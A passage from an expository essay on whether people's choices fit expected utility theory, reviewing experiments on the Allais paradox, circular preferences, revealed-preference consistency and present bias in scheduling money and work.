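
0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m).

But if she prefers D to C, then 0.10·u($5m) > 0.11·u($1m), which is the exact opposite.

*The Allais Paradox* (Mongin, 2018) explains why the paradox is attributed to a failure of independence. Take a lottery L that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Option A gives an 11% chance of $1 million, option B gives an 11% chance of L, and both pay $1 million the rest of the time. Options C and D offer the same 11% chances of $1 million and L, respectively, but pay nothing the rest of the time. By independence, a person's preference between $1 million and L should determine both the choice between A and B and the choice between C and D. This reasoning also relies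 on multiplying the probabilities when one gamble is the prize in another, so someone who rejects that step could choose A and D without rejecting independence.

Allais's second problem, now called the common-ratio effect, is simpler. In a version by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The first preference implies that u($3,000) > 0.8·u($4,000). The second implies that 0.25·u($3,000) < 0.20·u($4,000). Multiplying the second inequality by four gives u($3,000) < 0.8·u($4,000), which contradicts the first. Gustafsson's money pump for independence involved preferences of this kind.

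### When the effects appear, vanish and reverse

These effects depend a great deal on how the experimenter asks the question, although textbooks often present them as settled facts about people. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022), they reanalysed 143 versions of the common-ratio problem from 39 articles. They counted an effect as present if significantly more people broke independence in Allais's direction than in the opposite one.

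| | Usual effect | No effect | Reversed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allais paradox | 38 (47%) | 27 (33%) | 16 (20%) |
| Common-ratio effect | 85 (59%) | 43 (30%) | 15 (10%) |

The Allais paradox is most likely to appear when the prizes are huge and imaginary, and when the middle prize is close to the top one. In one large Dutch sample, 49% of people broke the independence axiom when the prizes were imaginary millions, 21% when they were small imaginary sums and 26% when they were small real sums. The size of the prizes seems to have mattered more in that study than whether they were real. Among students answering the small-stakes questions in a laboratory, only 5% to 8% broke the axiom.

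The paradox tends to reverse when the riskier option takes probability from the middle prize and splits it equally between the top prize and nothing. In Allais's own question, B moves eleven tickets away from $1 million, ten to $5 million and one to nothing. In a version with an equal split, people first choose between a middle prize for sure and a gamble with a 25% chance of the top prize, a 50% chance of the middle prize and a 25% chance of nothing. The second question offers a 50% chance of the middle prize or a 25% chance of the top one. In one such experiment with 70 people, 44% took the gamble in the first question and the safer option in the second, and only 4% followed Allais's pattern of taking the sure prize and then the riskier option.

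The way the gambles are described also affects how often people break independence. When the economist John Conlisk put Allais's questions to 236 people in the usual form, 44% broke independence in Allais's direction and 7% in the other. He gave another 212 people a version in which the same gambles unfolded in three steps, and 11% broke it in Allais's direction and 17% in the other. This suggests many people apply independence readily once they can see which part the two options share. Alternatively, they may feel differently about a gamble that unfolds in steps, in which case they have broken the rule about multiplying odds.

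The common-ratio effect depends on similar features. It is more common when the prizes are large and imaginary, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters state the probabilities plainly and don't break the gamble into stages. Scaling the chances down sharply, as Allais did when he cut them to a hundredth, also makes it more common. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that cutting the chances to a hundredth instead of a quarter makes people about 13 percentage points more likely to show the effect. Earlier work by one of them found that moving the middle prize away from the top one could reverse it.

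Scaling down the probabilities may matter because it makes the two options nearly equal in expected utility, and people make more mistakes when the options are close. Suppose everyone prefers the safer option in both questions, but 5% choose the riskier one by mistake in the first question and 40% do in the second. Then 38% will seem to show the common-ratio effect (0.95 × 0.4) and only 3% the reverse (0.05 × 0.6), although everyone's preferences satisfy independence. So finding more people who show the effect than its reverse isn't enough to refute the simple error model.

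A reversal by the majority, which that model rules out, is much stronger evidence. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, 59 of 72 people chose the sure prize in the first Allais question, but 60 of the 72 chose the riskier option in the second. At most 35% of them could have given a pair of answers consistent with expected utility. Conditions were nearly ideal for producing the paradox, because the sure prize was almost as large as the top prize and the prizes were hypothetical. The reversal still needs an explanation, because something other than random slips pushed most people in the same direction.

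Since experimenters choose the designs, we can't treat the 47% and 59% as estimates of how often people break independence in daily life. Blavatskyy and colleagues similarly say that the record would look different if researchers had favoured other designs.

### What people are avoiding

The usual explanation of the Allais choices is that certainty has a special appeal. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020), in *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty*, noticed that A is also the only one of the four options that can't leave a person with nothing, so people may choose it for that reason instead. To tell these explanations apart, they gave 96 people six versions of the choice. In each version, both options had an 89% chance of paying the same amount, which ranged from nothing to $20 across the versions. The safer option paid $8 with the remaining 11% probability, while the riskier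 one paid $10 with 10% probability and nothing with 1% probability.

If the shared amount is $20, neither option is certain, but the safer one still guarantees at least $8. Someone who likes certainty should take the safer option only when the shared amount is also $8. Someone who wants to avoid ending up with nothing should take it whenever the shared amount is more than zero. Nobody followed the first pattern, and 14% followed the second. Another 52% made choices that fit expected utility all six times. The other patterns were no more common than random choice would produce. Further tests that replaced the zeros with $1 suggested that people were reacting to getting nothing, and not just to getting a small amount.

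Defenders of expected utility can respond by redescribing the outcomes, as they would for the mother who tosses a coin. They can say that winning nothing is worse after turning down a sure prize than when winning nothing was likely anyway. That is a reasonable description of someone who would regret a lost million for years, but it is less convincing for someone who loses $8 in a laboratory and soon forgets it.

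### Asking people whether they made a mistake

Allais put his questions to the American statistician Leonard Savage in Paris in 1952. Savage was working on his own version of expected utility theory, and his answers violated it. On reflection he changed them to fit the theory, and later wrote that he had "corrected an error". The table of tickets shows his reasoning. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If we cover up that column, A is identical to C and B is identical to D.

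Allais thought that Savage's first answer was right. Mongin argues that Allais meant the paradox as an argument about what a rational and very prudent person may choose, though many economists now read it as a finding about how people behave. A defender of Allais could say that the last column matters because it determines whether the chooser is giving up something she could have had for certain. Savage could reply that if she draws one of the first eleven tickets, the prizes on the other 89 are of no use to her.

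One statistician's change of mind doesn't tell us much about other people, especially when the statistician has a theory to defend. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes two ways of testing whether people endorse an axiom. One is to confront them directly about their choices. The other is to explain the axiom in the abstract, ask whether they want to follow it, and then show them where their choices break it.

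In 1974, Slovic and Tversky put Allais's questions to 29 people and then showed each person the opposing argument. People who had broken the independence axiom read Savage's argument for it, and people who had obeyed it read Allais's argument against it. When they answered again, breaking the axiom was still the most common response. But the sample was small and the prizes were imaginary.

Researchers at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. At first, 60 people broke independence, about equally often in each direction. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of these 60 switched to obeying the axiom. But after reading Allais's argument, 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to breaking it, 31 of them in the direction he recommended. The total number who broke it therefore barely changed, from 60 to 61, but 50 people now broke it in Allais's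 direction and only 11 in the other.

The researchers concluded that it can be reasonable to break the axiom. Their results count against the idea that everyone accepts independence once somebody explains it. They also suggest that people who had broken it in the unusual direction, for which nobody offered a reason, were often just making mistakes. But 44% of the subjects changed sides after reading a single paragraph, which is hard to reconcile with a firm preference either way. The strongest evidence of a settled view comes from the 17 who made Allais's choices both before and after reading Savage's argument, and the 54 who obeyed independence both before and after reading Allais's.

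Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used the abstract method with 110 people, mostly students. They presented six axioms as rules, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. For each rule, people decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that this decision might determine their pay. The researchers also included the opposite of each axiom, to find out whether people would accept any rule they were offered. Everyone then chose between lotteries, which the researchers had picked because people often break the axioms when choosing between them.

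Most people (83%) accepted the independence axiom, and 14% accepted its opposite. Yet 75% of those who accepted independence later broke it. Across the six axioms, people who had accepted an axiom were no less likely to break it than people who hadn't.

The researchers then showed people each conflict and let them drop the rule, change their choices, do both or do nothing. Across all six axioms, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts, kept their choices but dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in 37%. For independence alone, about a third of the people who had a conflict changed their choices and about a sixth dropped the rule, so around half did neither.

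Nielsen and Rehbeck take these revisions as evidence that breaking an axiom can be a mistake by a person's own standards, though they don't claim that it always is. In their shorter online experiment on independence, people who scored lower on a test of whether they stop to check an intuitive answer were more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom. This makes the revisions harder to interpret, because we would expect the opposite if they resulted from careful thought.

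Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data axiom by axiom. They agree that people say they want to follow the axioms, but found no evidence that people regard breaking independence as a mistake. They did find such evidence for transitivity and for a different axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives. This axiom requires someone who picks an option from three to still pick it when one of the other two is removed. A new experiment with 451 people focused on this axiom, so their conclusion about independence comes from the original data.

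Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise that they have broken a more demanding axiom, even when someone points it out. If so, a person who keeps her original choices may not be rejecting independence. This is a problem for both methods, because her second answer looks the same whether she considered the axiom and rejected it or didn't understand the explanation.

Mongin proposes that researchers ask people for their reasons as well as their choices, and pay special attention to those whose reasons show that they thought the problem through. He draws the idea from a handful of experiments that Allais's followers ran in the 1970s. It would distinguish people who reject the independence axiom after careful thought from people who are confused, provided that researchers don't treat agreement with the axiom they favour as a sign of clear thinking.

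The evidence so far fully supports neither Savage nor Allais. Most people approve of independence when it is stated as a general rule, but many still violate it, and only some of those want to change their choices when they find out. A minority seem to hold Allais's view and keep to it under pressure.

### A ranking that breaks independence

Someone who stands by A and D can still be maximising something other than expected utility. In the early 1980s the economist John Quiggin proposed a theory, now called rank-dependent utility, in which people weight each outcome by its rank among the possible outcomes as well as its probability. Kahneman and Tversky later built the same idea into a revised version of prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk.

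The theory uses a function w that turns probabilities into weights, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The weight on an outcome is

w(chance of doing at least this well) − w(chance of doing better)

and the value of a lottery is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its weight. If w(p) is always equal to p, this is ordinary expected utility.

Suppose someone's utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 1.2, and that w(0.10) = 0.18, w(0.11) = 0.19 and w(0.99) = 0.91. In option B, the $5 million gets a weight of 0.18, the $1 million gets 0.91 − 0.18 = 0.73, and nothing gets the remaining 0.09. The four options are then worth:

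- A: 1
- B: 0.18 × 1.2 + 0.73 × 1 ≈ 0.95
- C: 0.19 × 1 = 0.19
- D: 0.18 × 1.2 ≈ 0.22

So she chooses A and D. The 1% chance of nothing in B counts as if it were 9%, while reducing the chance of winning from 11% to 10% lowers its weight by only 0.01. A function of this shape, steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between, can also produce the common-ratio effect.

Probability weighting can't explain everything. In the experiment where 44% of people reversed the usual pattern, those people acted as if going from a 25% chance to a 50% chance mattered more than going from 75% to certainty. With the usual shape of weighting function it matters less, so no choice of utilities will produce their answers. Another shape would fit them, but it wouldn't explain the original paradox as well. Blavatskyy and colleagues sensibly conclude that a good theory should predict when these effects will appear and when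 they won't.

### The same pattern without any risk

If the weights reflect how a person feels about risk, they should disappear when there is no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by asking people to value sets of 100 boxes. One set had $25 in each of 90 boxes and nothing in the other ten. A lottery paid the contents of one box opened at random. What Oprea calls a mirror paid a hundredth of the total in all the boxes, which for this set is $22.50 for certain.

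A mirror that pays $22.50 is worth $22.50 to anyone, however cautious. But people undervalued mirrors with many full boxes and overvalued those with few, by roughly the same amount as they did with lotteries. People who did this more with lotteries also did it more with mirrors. Oprea concludes that much of what economists call probability weighting comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth.

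In a comment on the paper, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) instead attribute its result to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the subjects got at least one comprehension question wrong, and Banki and colleagues argue that these people produced the result. They also chose clearly worse options five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. Many of them may have priced mirrors like lotteries because they mistook one for the other.

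Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, answers that the pattern disappears only if one drops everyone who made any error and also uses the median. Among the people who made no errors, the pattern remains in the average. A minority of these careful subjects may therefore misjudge mirrors while the typical one values them about right. If so, complexity explains some people's weights but perhaps not most people's.

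None of these tasks was an Allais problem. The result plausibly extends to A and D, since the same weights explain both, but someone would have to run the Allais questions without risk to confirm it. Oprea also denies that his paper rejects prospect theory, which has always been a description of behaviour and can predict people's choices correctly whether its weights are tastes or errors.

The difference between tastes and errors matters a good deal for the claim that each choice is an optimisation. If the weights are tastes, someone who chooses A and D picks the option she ranks highest both times, and only (c), the claim that she maximises expected utility, is false. If the weights are errors, she may have a ranking that obeys independence but have failed to follow it, in which case (a) is also false of at least one of her choices. Oprea allows for a third possibility, that such errors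 are the best a person can do given the effort of working out the right answer. We can't tell from the Allais choices alone which of these is right, and the choices don't count against (b).

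## Whether preferences run in circles

Someone who violates independence, like the mother who would rather toss a coin for the treat, can still rank her options. But if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits those preferences. Circular preferences therefore contradict claim (b), whereas the Allais choices are consistent with it.

Circular preferences are hard to detect, because people often answer the same question differently on different days. A single circle in someone's answers might come from a slip or a change of mind. Since 1969, researchers have disagreed about how to recognise circular preferences in answers that vary, and they have drawn opposite conclusions from the same eight students' answers.

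### Tversky's eight students

Tversky's experiment used five lotteries, in which the prize falls and the chance of winning rises from lottery a to lottery e. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes how he selected the students. In a pretest, 18 students chose three times between each pair of neighbouring lotteries and three times between a and e. Tversky kept the eight who tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours but the better chance of winning when comparing a and e. In the main experiment, he had them choose 20 times between each pair and mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. After each session, the students played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

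Tversky took a student to prefer one lottery to another if the student chose it more than half the time. He then tested a condition called weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(xy) ≥ 1/2 and P(yz) ≥ 1/2, then P(xz) ≥ 1/2

where P(xy) is the probability of choosing x over y. The first student on his list, whom we can call Student 1, chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time, but a over e only 15% of the time. These majority choices form a circle. Tversky concluded that five of the eight students violated the condition by more than chance could explain.

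But violating it doesn't show that a person's preferences are circular, because she can violate it even if every choice she makes follows a transitive ranking. Jim's adviser, for example, violates it by always picking the nearest meeting place.

Majority choices can also form a circle by luck, especially when a person hardly cares which option she gets. Suppose someone is indifferent between all five lotteries and tosses a coin each time. Her choice probabilities are all 1/2, so they satisfy the condition. But in any run of choices, each of the ten pairs will probably have a small majority for one lottery. The ten majorities can fall in 1,024 ways, and only 120 of them fit a ranking of the five lotteries. If we ignore ties, her majority choices will therefore contain a circle 88% of the time.

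A good test has to allow for such accidents. Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had used a standard statistical formula that doesn't apply to conditions of this kind. With a corrected formula, only one of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper from the two decades before their own, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

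Regenwetter and colleagues also tested whether the eight students' choices fitted the mixture model, in which each choice follows some transitive ranking but the ranking varies. Six students had choice percentages that broke at least one of the triangle inequalities the model requires, but for most of them the excess was small enough to be due to chance. Only one student clearly failed the test, and another was borderline. Tversky had picked these eight out of 18 because their preferences seemed to run in circles, so even the one clear failure might be due to chance.

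Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't screened. The students chose between updated versions of Tversky's lotteries, between lotteries with equal average winnings, and between chances of winning prizes such as 40 coffees or 40 film rentals. Each student made 818 choices. One student clearly violated the mixture model in both sets of money lotteries, and nobody did in the third set. They also simulated 1,000 people whose choice probabilities violated the model, and their test detected 77% of them. They concluded there is little evidence of circular preferences.

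### What the percentages leave out

Birnbaum (2011) made the main objection to this conclusion in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. He agreed that weak stochastic transitivity is a poor test, but argued that the triangle inequality is too, because both use only the overall percentages.

In one of his examples, a person compares A with B, B with C and A with C once in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. In the other 34 she reverses all three choices, so her choices are circular in every round. But overall she chooses A over B 66% of the time, B over C 66% and A over C 34%. That gives 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which satisfies the triangle inequality. Jim's adviser has almost the same percentages, though her choices are never circular.

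We need to know which combination of answers each person gave to tell these two people apart. Nobody can check this for Tversky's students, because only the percentages survive.

Birnbaum also objected to Regenwetter and colleagues' assumption that each answer is a fresh draw from the same distribution, so that an early answer doesn't help to predict a later one. Birnbaum found in their data that 15 of the 18 students gave less similar answers in rounds that were further apart. This would happen if, for example, someone gradually became bolder over several hundred choices. Regenwetter and others replied in 2013 that the assumption was acceptable for these data, and Birnbaum disputed their reply.

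His own method, the true-and-error model, distinguishes slips from changes of mind by having people answer each question twice in the same sitting. It assumes that a person's preferences stay the same during a sitting, so if she gives two different answers, one must be a slip. The model allows her preferences to change between sittings and doesn't require them to be transitive.

Suppose we ask someone to choose between A and B twice in each of 100 sittings. She picks A both times in 57 sittings, B both times in 25, and one of each in 18. In the simplest model of mistakes, an 18% switching rate implies that she slips on 10% of her choices. If she prefers A in a proportion p of the sittings, she should pick A twice in a proportion 0.81p + 0.01(1 − p) of all sittings. This equals 0.57 when p is 0.7, so under this model she preferred A in about 70 sittings and B in about 30. If her two answers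 in each sitting had been independent, she would have picked one of each in about 45 sittings instead of 18.

When someone often repeats the same circle within a sitting, slips are an unlikely explanation. Suppose a person makes each of the three choices in a circle twice in one sitting, and slips 10% of the time. If her ranking is transitive, her choices will form any particular circle at most about 8% of the time, and will form it both times in less than 1% of sittings. If her preferences really form that circle, her choices will form it both times in 53% of sittings (0.9⁶).

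Despite his objections, Birnbaum agreed in 2011 that the evidence for Tversky's kind of circle was weak. He and Gutierrez had run an experiment with 327 people, using lotteries like Tversky's but with prizes 100 times larger. They had estimated that only about 1% of people had truly circular preferences among the three lotteries they analysed.

### Gambles designed to produce circles

He found more of them with a different set of gambles, which Butler and Pogrebna designed in 2018. One trio was:

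- X, which pays £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise
- Y, which always pays £10
- Z, which pays £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise

If someone plays X and Y separately, X pays more two times out of three. Y pays more than Z two times out of three, and Z pays more than X five times out of nine. So a person who always picks the gamble that will probably pay more will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

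Butler and Pogrebna asked 100 people twice about this trio and ten similar ones. In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (2020), Birnbaum applied his method to their answers. For this trio, nobody gave the likelier-winner circle both times, while 26 people gave the opposite circle both times, choosing Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Birnbaum estimated that 51% of people truly had these preferences, and that the average over all 11 trios was 18%.

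The 51% figure is doubtful because the model fitted the answers about this trio badly. People also had to rank the three gambles between the two rounds of questions, which may have changed their preferences. But it is hard to believe that 26 people out of 100 made the same combination of slips twice.

A group result like this could come from a few people who always have circular preferences or from many who sometimes do. To find out which, Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gave 24 students four of the trios, asking each question twice in each of 30 sittings. He left out two students who seemed to be answering at random. Of the other 22, seven showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least some of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their preferences changed during the study. But for 20 of the 22, the most common pattern was transitive.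 Only one student chose the option more likely to win nearly all the time, and so had circular preferences throughout.

Another student mostly gave transitive answers about two of the trios at first, but in the last eight sittings gave the likelier-winner circle for all four trios, both times. This student's overall percentages still satisfy the triangle inequality for every trio, because the earlier answers offset the later ones. The student would therefore have passed the older test, despite clearly having circular preferences for a while.

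The study also shows that transitive preferences needn't be sensible. As a check on attention, each sitting included a choice between $8 for certain and a gamble with equal chances of $10, $9 and $8. The gamble can't pay less than $8 and will probably pay more. Five students failed checks like this more than half the time, and two of them failed every time, though they were almost perfectly consistent. They seem to have followed a rule of taking whichever option had the narrower range of prizes, which never leads to circular preferences.

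### Different verdicts on the same answers

In 2014, Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober reanalysed the answers of Tversky's eight students using Bayes factors. An ordinary significance test treats a person as transitive unless her answers would be very surprising if she were, so she can pass just because there is too little data. A Bayes factor instead compares how probable her answers are under two hypotheses. Here, one hypothesis was that her choice probabilities satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, or the mixture model, and the other was that they could be anything.

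The number of students who fail depends heavily on the method:

| Analysis of Tversky's eight students | Fail weak stochastic transitivity | Fail the mixture model |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky, 1969 | 5 | not tested |
| Iverson and Falmagne, 1985 | 1 | not tested |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, 2011 | not tested | 1, and 1 borderline |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014 | 6 | 3 |
| Ranyard and colleagues, 2024, with newer significance tests | 3 | the same 2 |

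Two methods give different results for Student 1. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, if the mixture model were true of this student, chance would produce answers at least this far outside its limits about a third of the time, so their significance test didn't reject it. But the Bayes factor is about ten to one against the model. The significance test uses whichever mixture of rankings best fits the student's answers, and that one fits quite well. The Bayes factor averages over all the mixtures the model allows, and most of them fit badly.

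Ranyard and colleagues also compared the transitive models with two definite accounts of how circles arise. One is a version of the rule Tversky proposed, in which people ignore differences in the chance of winning until they reach a threshold. In the other, people take both differences into account, but the chance of winning gradually matters more as the lotteries get further apart. If two lotteries are d steps apart on Tversky's list, the strength of preference for the larger prize is

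s = a₀ + a₁·d

and the probability of choosing the larger prize is exp(s)/(1 + exp(s)). For Student 1, the best-fitting line is s = 2.52 − 0.98d. This student should therefore choose the larger prize 82%, 64%, 40% and 20% of the time when the lotteries are one, two, three and four steps apart. The actual averages were 81%, 65%, 42.5% and 15%.

Someone with a threshold would switch suddenly from the larger prize to the better chance. Most people whose choices went in circles switched gradually, as Student 1 did. In the significance tests, the gradual model explained circular choices better for about a fifth of the participants, and the threshold model did so for only two. So Tversky may have been right that some people's preferences go in circles but wrong about the reason. However, the gradual model was made for this one task, and Ranyard and colleagues don't claim it will work elsewhere.

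They applied these models to Tversky's experiment and four repetitions of it, with 116 participants in all. They had no data on 26 of these, whom Tversky and another researcher, Montgomery, had screened out. The best-supported model violated both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality for 26 of the other 90, and only weak stochastic transitivity for another 15.

These figures include 13 people whom Tversky and Montgomery had selected because their preferences seemed likely to run in circles. In the three experiments without such selection, the best-supported model violated both conditions for 19 of 77 people (25%) and only weak stochastic transitivity for 12 (16%). The share for whom it violated both differed considerably between experiments, from 0 of 18 people in the one by Regenwetter and colleagues to 8 of 29 in one by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober and 11 of 30 in one by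 Kalenscher and others.

Ranyard and colleagues also used people's choices in a pretest or a related task to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity. About two-thirds of the 29 people they picked out violated it, compared with only about 15% of the others. If preferences ran in circles only by chance, it would be hard to predict whose would.

Birnbaum's objection applies to this analysis too, since it also relies on percentages and treats the answers as independent. But percentages are more informative when the same three lotteries violate both conditions. Student 1's choices between a, c and e do, since 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. The mixture model can't explain this total by adding random slips, because slips pull every percentage towards 50%. Without them, the 70% and the 60% would have been higher and the 15% lower, so the total would have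 been even higher. If the model is right, the total can only be above 1 because of chance in the sample. Across the five experiments, 99 of 900 trios violated both conditions. Some of these violations are probably due to chance, because people answered each question only 10 or 20 times in some of the experiments.

The researchers disagree less about people than the table suggests, since none of them thinks that most people have circular preferences, even with lotteries designed to produce them. Birnbaum and Bahra's earlier search for people who follow a single circular rule across different gambles found hardly any. The researchers disagree mostly about what counts as a violation and which side has the burden of proof. Regenwetter and colleagues want evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt" before they accept that anyone's preferences are intransitive, whereas a Bayes factor compares transitive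 and intransitive models without favouring either by default.

The most reasonable reading is that a minority of people have circular preferences in some tasks, some of them only part of the time. For those people in those tasks, (b) is false. Claim (a) may still be true, as it is for the car buyer. Student 1 may have weighed e's better chance against its smaller prize and preferred it to a, but this preference didn't come from a ranking of all five lotteries.

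### Choosing from a budget

Another economic test uses choices about how to spend a budget. If a person buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, economists say that she has revealed a preference for the first. The generalised axiom of revealed preference requires that if she has revealed a preference for one basket over another, either directly or through a chain of such choices, she never buys the second when the first would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat showed in the 1960s that a person's purchases satisfy this condition if and only if some utility function, in which more is always better, fits them all.

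The goods can be sums of money that depend on a coin toss. Suppose someone has 40 points to spend. In the first problem, a dollar that she receives if the coin lands heads costs two points, and a dollar that she receives if it lands tails costs one. In the second problem, the prices are swapped.

- In the first problem, she chooses $16 on heads and $8 on tails. She could have had $8 on heads and $16 on tails for 32 points.
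- In the second, she chooses $8 on heads and $16 on tails. She could have had $16 on heads and $8 on tails for 32 points.

Each choice reveals a preference for a combination that she turned down in the other problem, even though it was cheaper there than the one she took. So no single utility function of this kind fits both choices.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious such contradictions are. It is the largest fraction, up to 1, by which we can multiply all her budgets and have no contradiction left in her choices. In each choice she had 40 points and turned down a combination costing 32. If we shrink the budgets to 32 points, the rejected combinations are no longer cheaper than the budget, and the contradiction disappears. Her index is therefore 32/40, or 0.8.

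Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 25 problems of this kind to 1,182 Dutch adults. The average index was 0.88, meaning the researchers had to shrink a person's budgets by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. People who scored one standard deviation higher tended to have 15% to 19% more household wealth, though this doesn't show that consistency makes people richer.

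To judge a score of 0.88, we need to know how someone choosing at random would do. Suppose she faced only the two problems above and picked any point on each budget line with equal probability. She would contradict herself only if she bought more than about $13.33 on the expensive side both times. The probability of that is 1/3 × 1/3, so she would pass eight times out of nine. With 25 problems, 300 pairs of choices could conflict, as could longer chains, so a random chooser would almost certainly contradict herself. In simulations of such experiments, random choosers also score well below 0.88 on average. The Dutch adults were therefore much more consistent than random choosers, though most weren't perfectly consistent.

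The index can make a person's choices look worse or better than they are. It depends on her worst contradictions, so one careless answer can lower it a lot. Her score also falls if her tastes change between problems, even if each choice was the best by her ranking at the time. But a person can also be consistent without choosing well, like the students who always took the narrower range of prizes. Someone who spends all her points on heads every time gets a perfect score, even when tails is much cheaper.

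A high score also doesn't show that someone maximises expected utility, since the axiom doesn't require independence. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2023) analysed three large budget experiments and found many people whose choices fit some utility function but not expected utility. For these people, the budget choices support (b) and count against (c).

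## Whether people reverse their own plans as time passes

A person whose choices fit a single ranking today may still abandon her plans next month. To find out whether she does, we have to ask her to choose between the same dated rewards twice, once in advance and once when the sooner reward is due.

In many experiments on present bias, people make all their choices on one day. Someone who takes $100 today over $105 next week, but would wait for the $105 if both dates were four weeks later, may be short of cash this week. If she expects to be paid by then, she will wait as planned. Someone else may be willing to wait in both cases today, then break her laptop in week four and need the $100 at once. Researchers who questioned them only once would wrongly expect the first person to reverse her plan and the second to keep hers.

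### Asking the same students again

Halevy put all three kinds of question to first-year students at the University of British Columbia in compulsory weekly tutorials, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. Each student filled in several lists of choices. Every line of one list offered $100 immediately or an amount between $99 and $110 a week later, and the line at which a student switched to the later payment showed how much she wanted in return for waiting. Another list offered $100 in four weeks or the same range of amounts in five weeks, and two more lists repeated these choices with a tenth of the money. Four weeks later, the students filled in the lists with immediate payments again.

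In this experiment, a coin toss decided whether a student's early or late choices about weeks four and five would count. She might therefore have given the same answers both times just to reduce her risk. Halevy later ran a second version, with a gap of five weeks, in which the students didn't know that they would be choosing again and only the late choices counted. The results were similar. For the $100 lists, they were:

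| Which answers agreed | Kept to her plan? | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Yes | 41 | 22 |
| Distant and repeat only | Yes | 15 | 3 |
| Near and distant only | No | 25 | 12 |
| Near and repeat only | No | 12 | 6 |
| None | No | 24 | 16 |
| Total | | 117 | 59 |

Slightly fewer than half of the students kept exactly to their plans, but 60% in the first experiment and 56% in the second stayed within $1 of them.

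A single round of questions would have misclassified 40 of the 117 students. Of these, 25 gave matching near and distant answers but later changed their minds, and 15 gave different answers but kept to their plan.

Present bias of the kind in Laibson's formula predicts that a student's near and repeat answers will agree, and that she will be more patient about the distant rewards. Only three students in the first experiment and five in the second answered this way. Most of the inconsistent students had preferences that changed between the two dates, which the formula doesn't allow.

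Some of this was probably due to a shortage of cash. In the first experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, which meant turning down 10% interest for a week. Halevy suggests that they were short of cash, and only four of them wanted the same amount for waiting on both dates. A student who is short of cash may want $100 at once without having changed her mind about rent or food, so her answers are compatible with a lasting utility function over the things she buys. But a shortage of cash can't explain everything, because only 55% of the remaining 92 students kept exactly to their plans.

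Distrust could explain why some students kept to a plan that looked present-biased. A student may take $100 today because she doubts that the experimenter will ever pay her later. But she may also think that if he is still paying people in week four, he will still be paying them in week five. She would then be more patient about the distant rewards, and would still be patient when week four came.

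Random slips should make people more patient about as often as less patient, so the direction of the changes is some evidence about whether they were slips. Of the students who departed from their plans, 37 of 61 in the first experiment and 22 of 34 in the second became less patient than they had planned to be. Halevy found that neither split differed significantly from half. Combining the experiments gives 59 of 95, though, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. So there was probably a modest overall shift towards impatience, though many students changed in each direction.

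We can't tell whether any one student made a mistake or changed her mind. Birnbaum's method for telling these apart would require her to fill in the same list twice on the same day, and no student did.

### Money and work

Because people can save and borrow, their choices about money are a poor guide to present bias. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) asked students at Berkeley to schedule dull work instead. The students copied blurry Greek letters and completed rows in Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute.

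In week one, the students divided tasks between weeks two and three at several rates of exchange. At one rate, each task done in week two saved half a task in week three. When week two came, they divided the tasks again. The computer then picked one choice from either week, and they had to do the work that choice specified. Everyone who finished the seven-week experiment received $100, however they had divided the work. The students also did ten tasks of each kind before every decision, which means that few can have changed their plans because they had just discovered how dull the work was.

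On average, the 80 students in the main analysis planned to do 26.6 tasks in week two but chose to do only 24.1 when the week arrived. The estimate of β was 0.89, meaning work next week counted for about 89% as much as the same work today. Seventy-five of these students also divided money between dates. The estimate of β for money was 0.97 or 0.99, depending on the delays included, so there was hardly any present bias. Students who showed more present bias about work were no more likely to show it about money.

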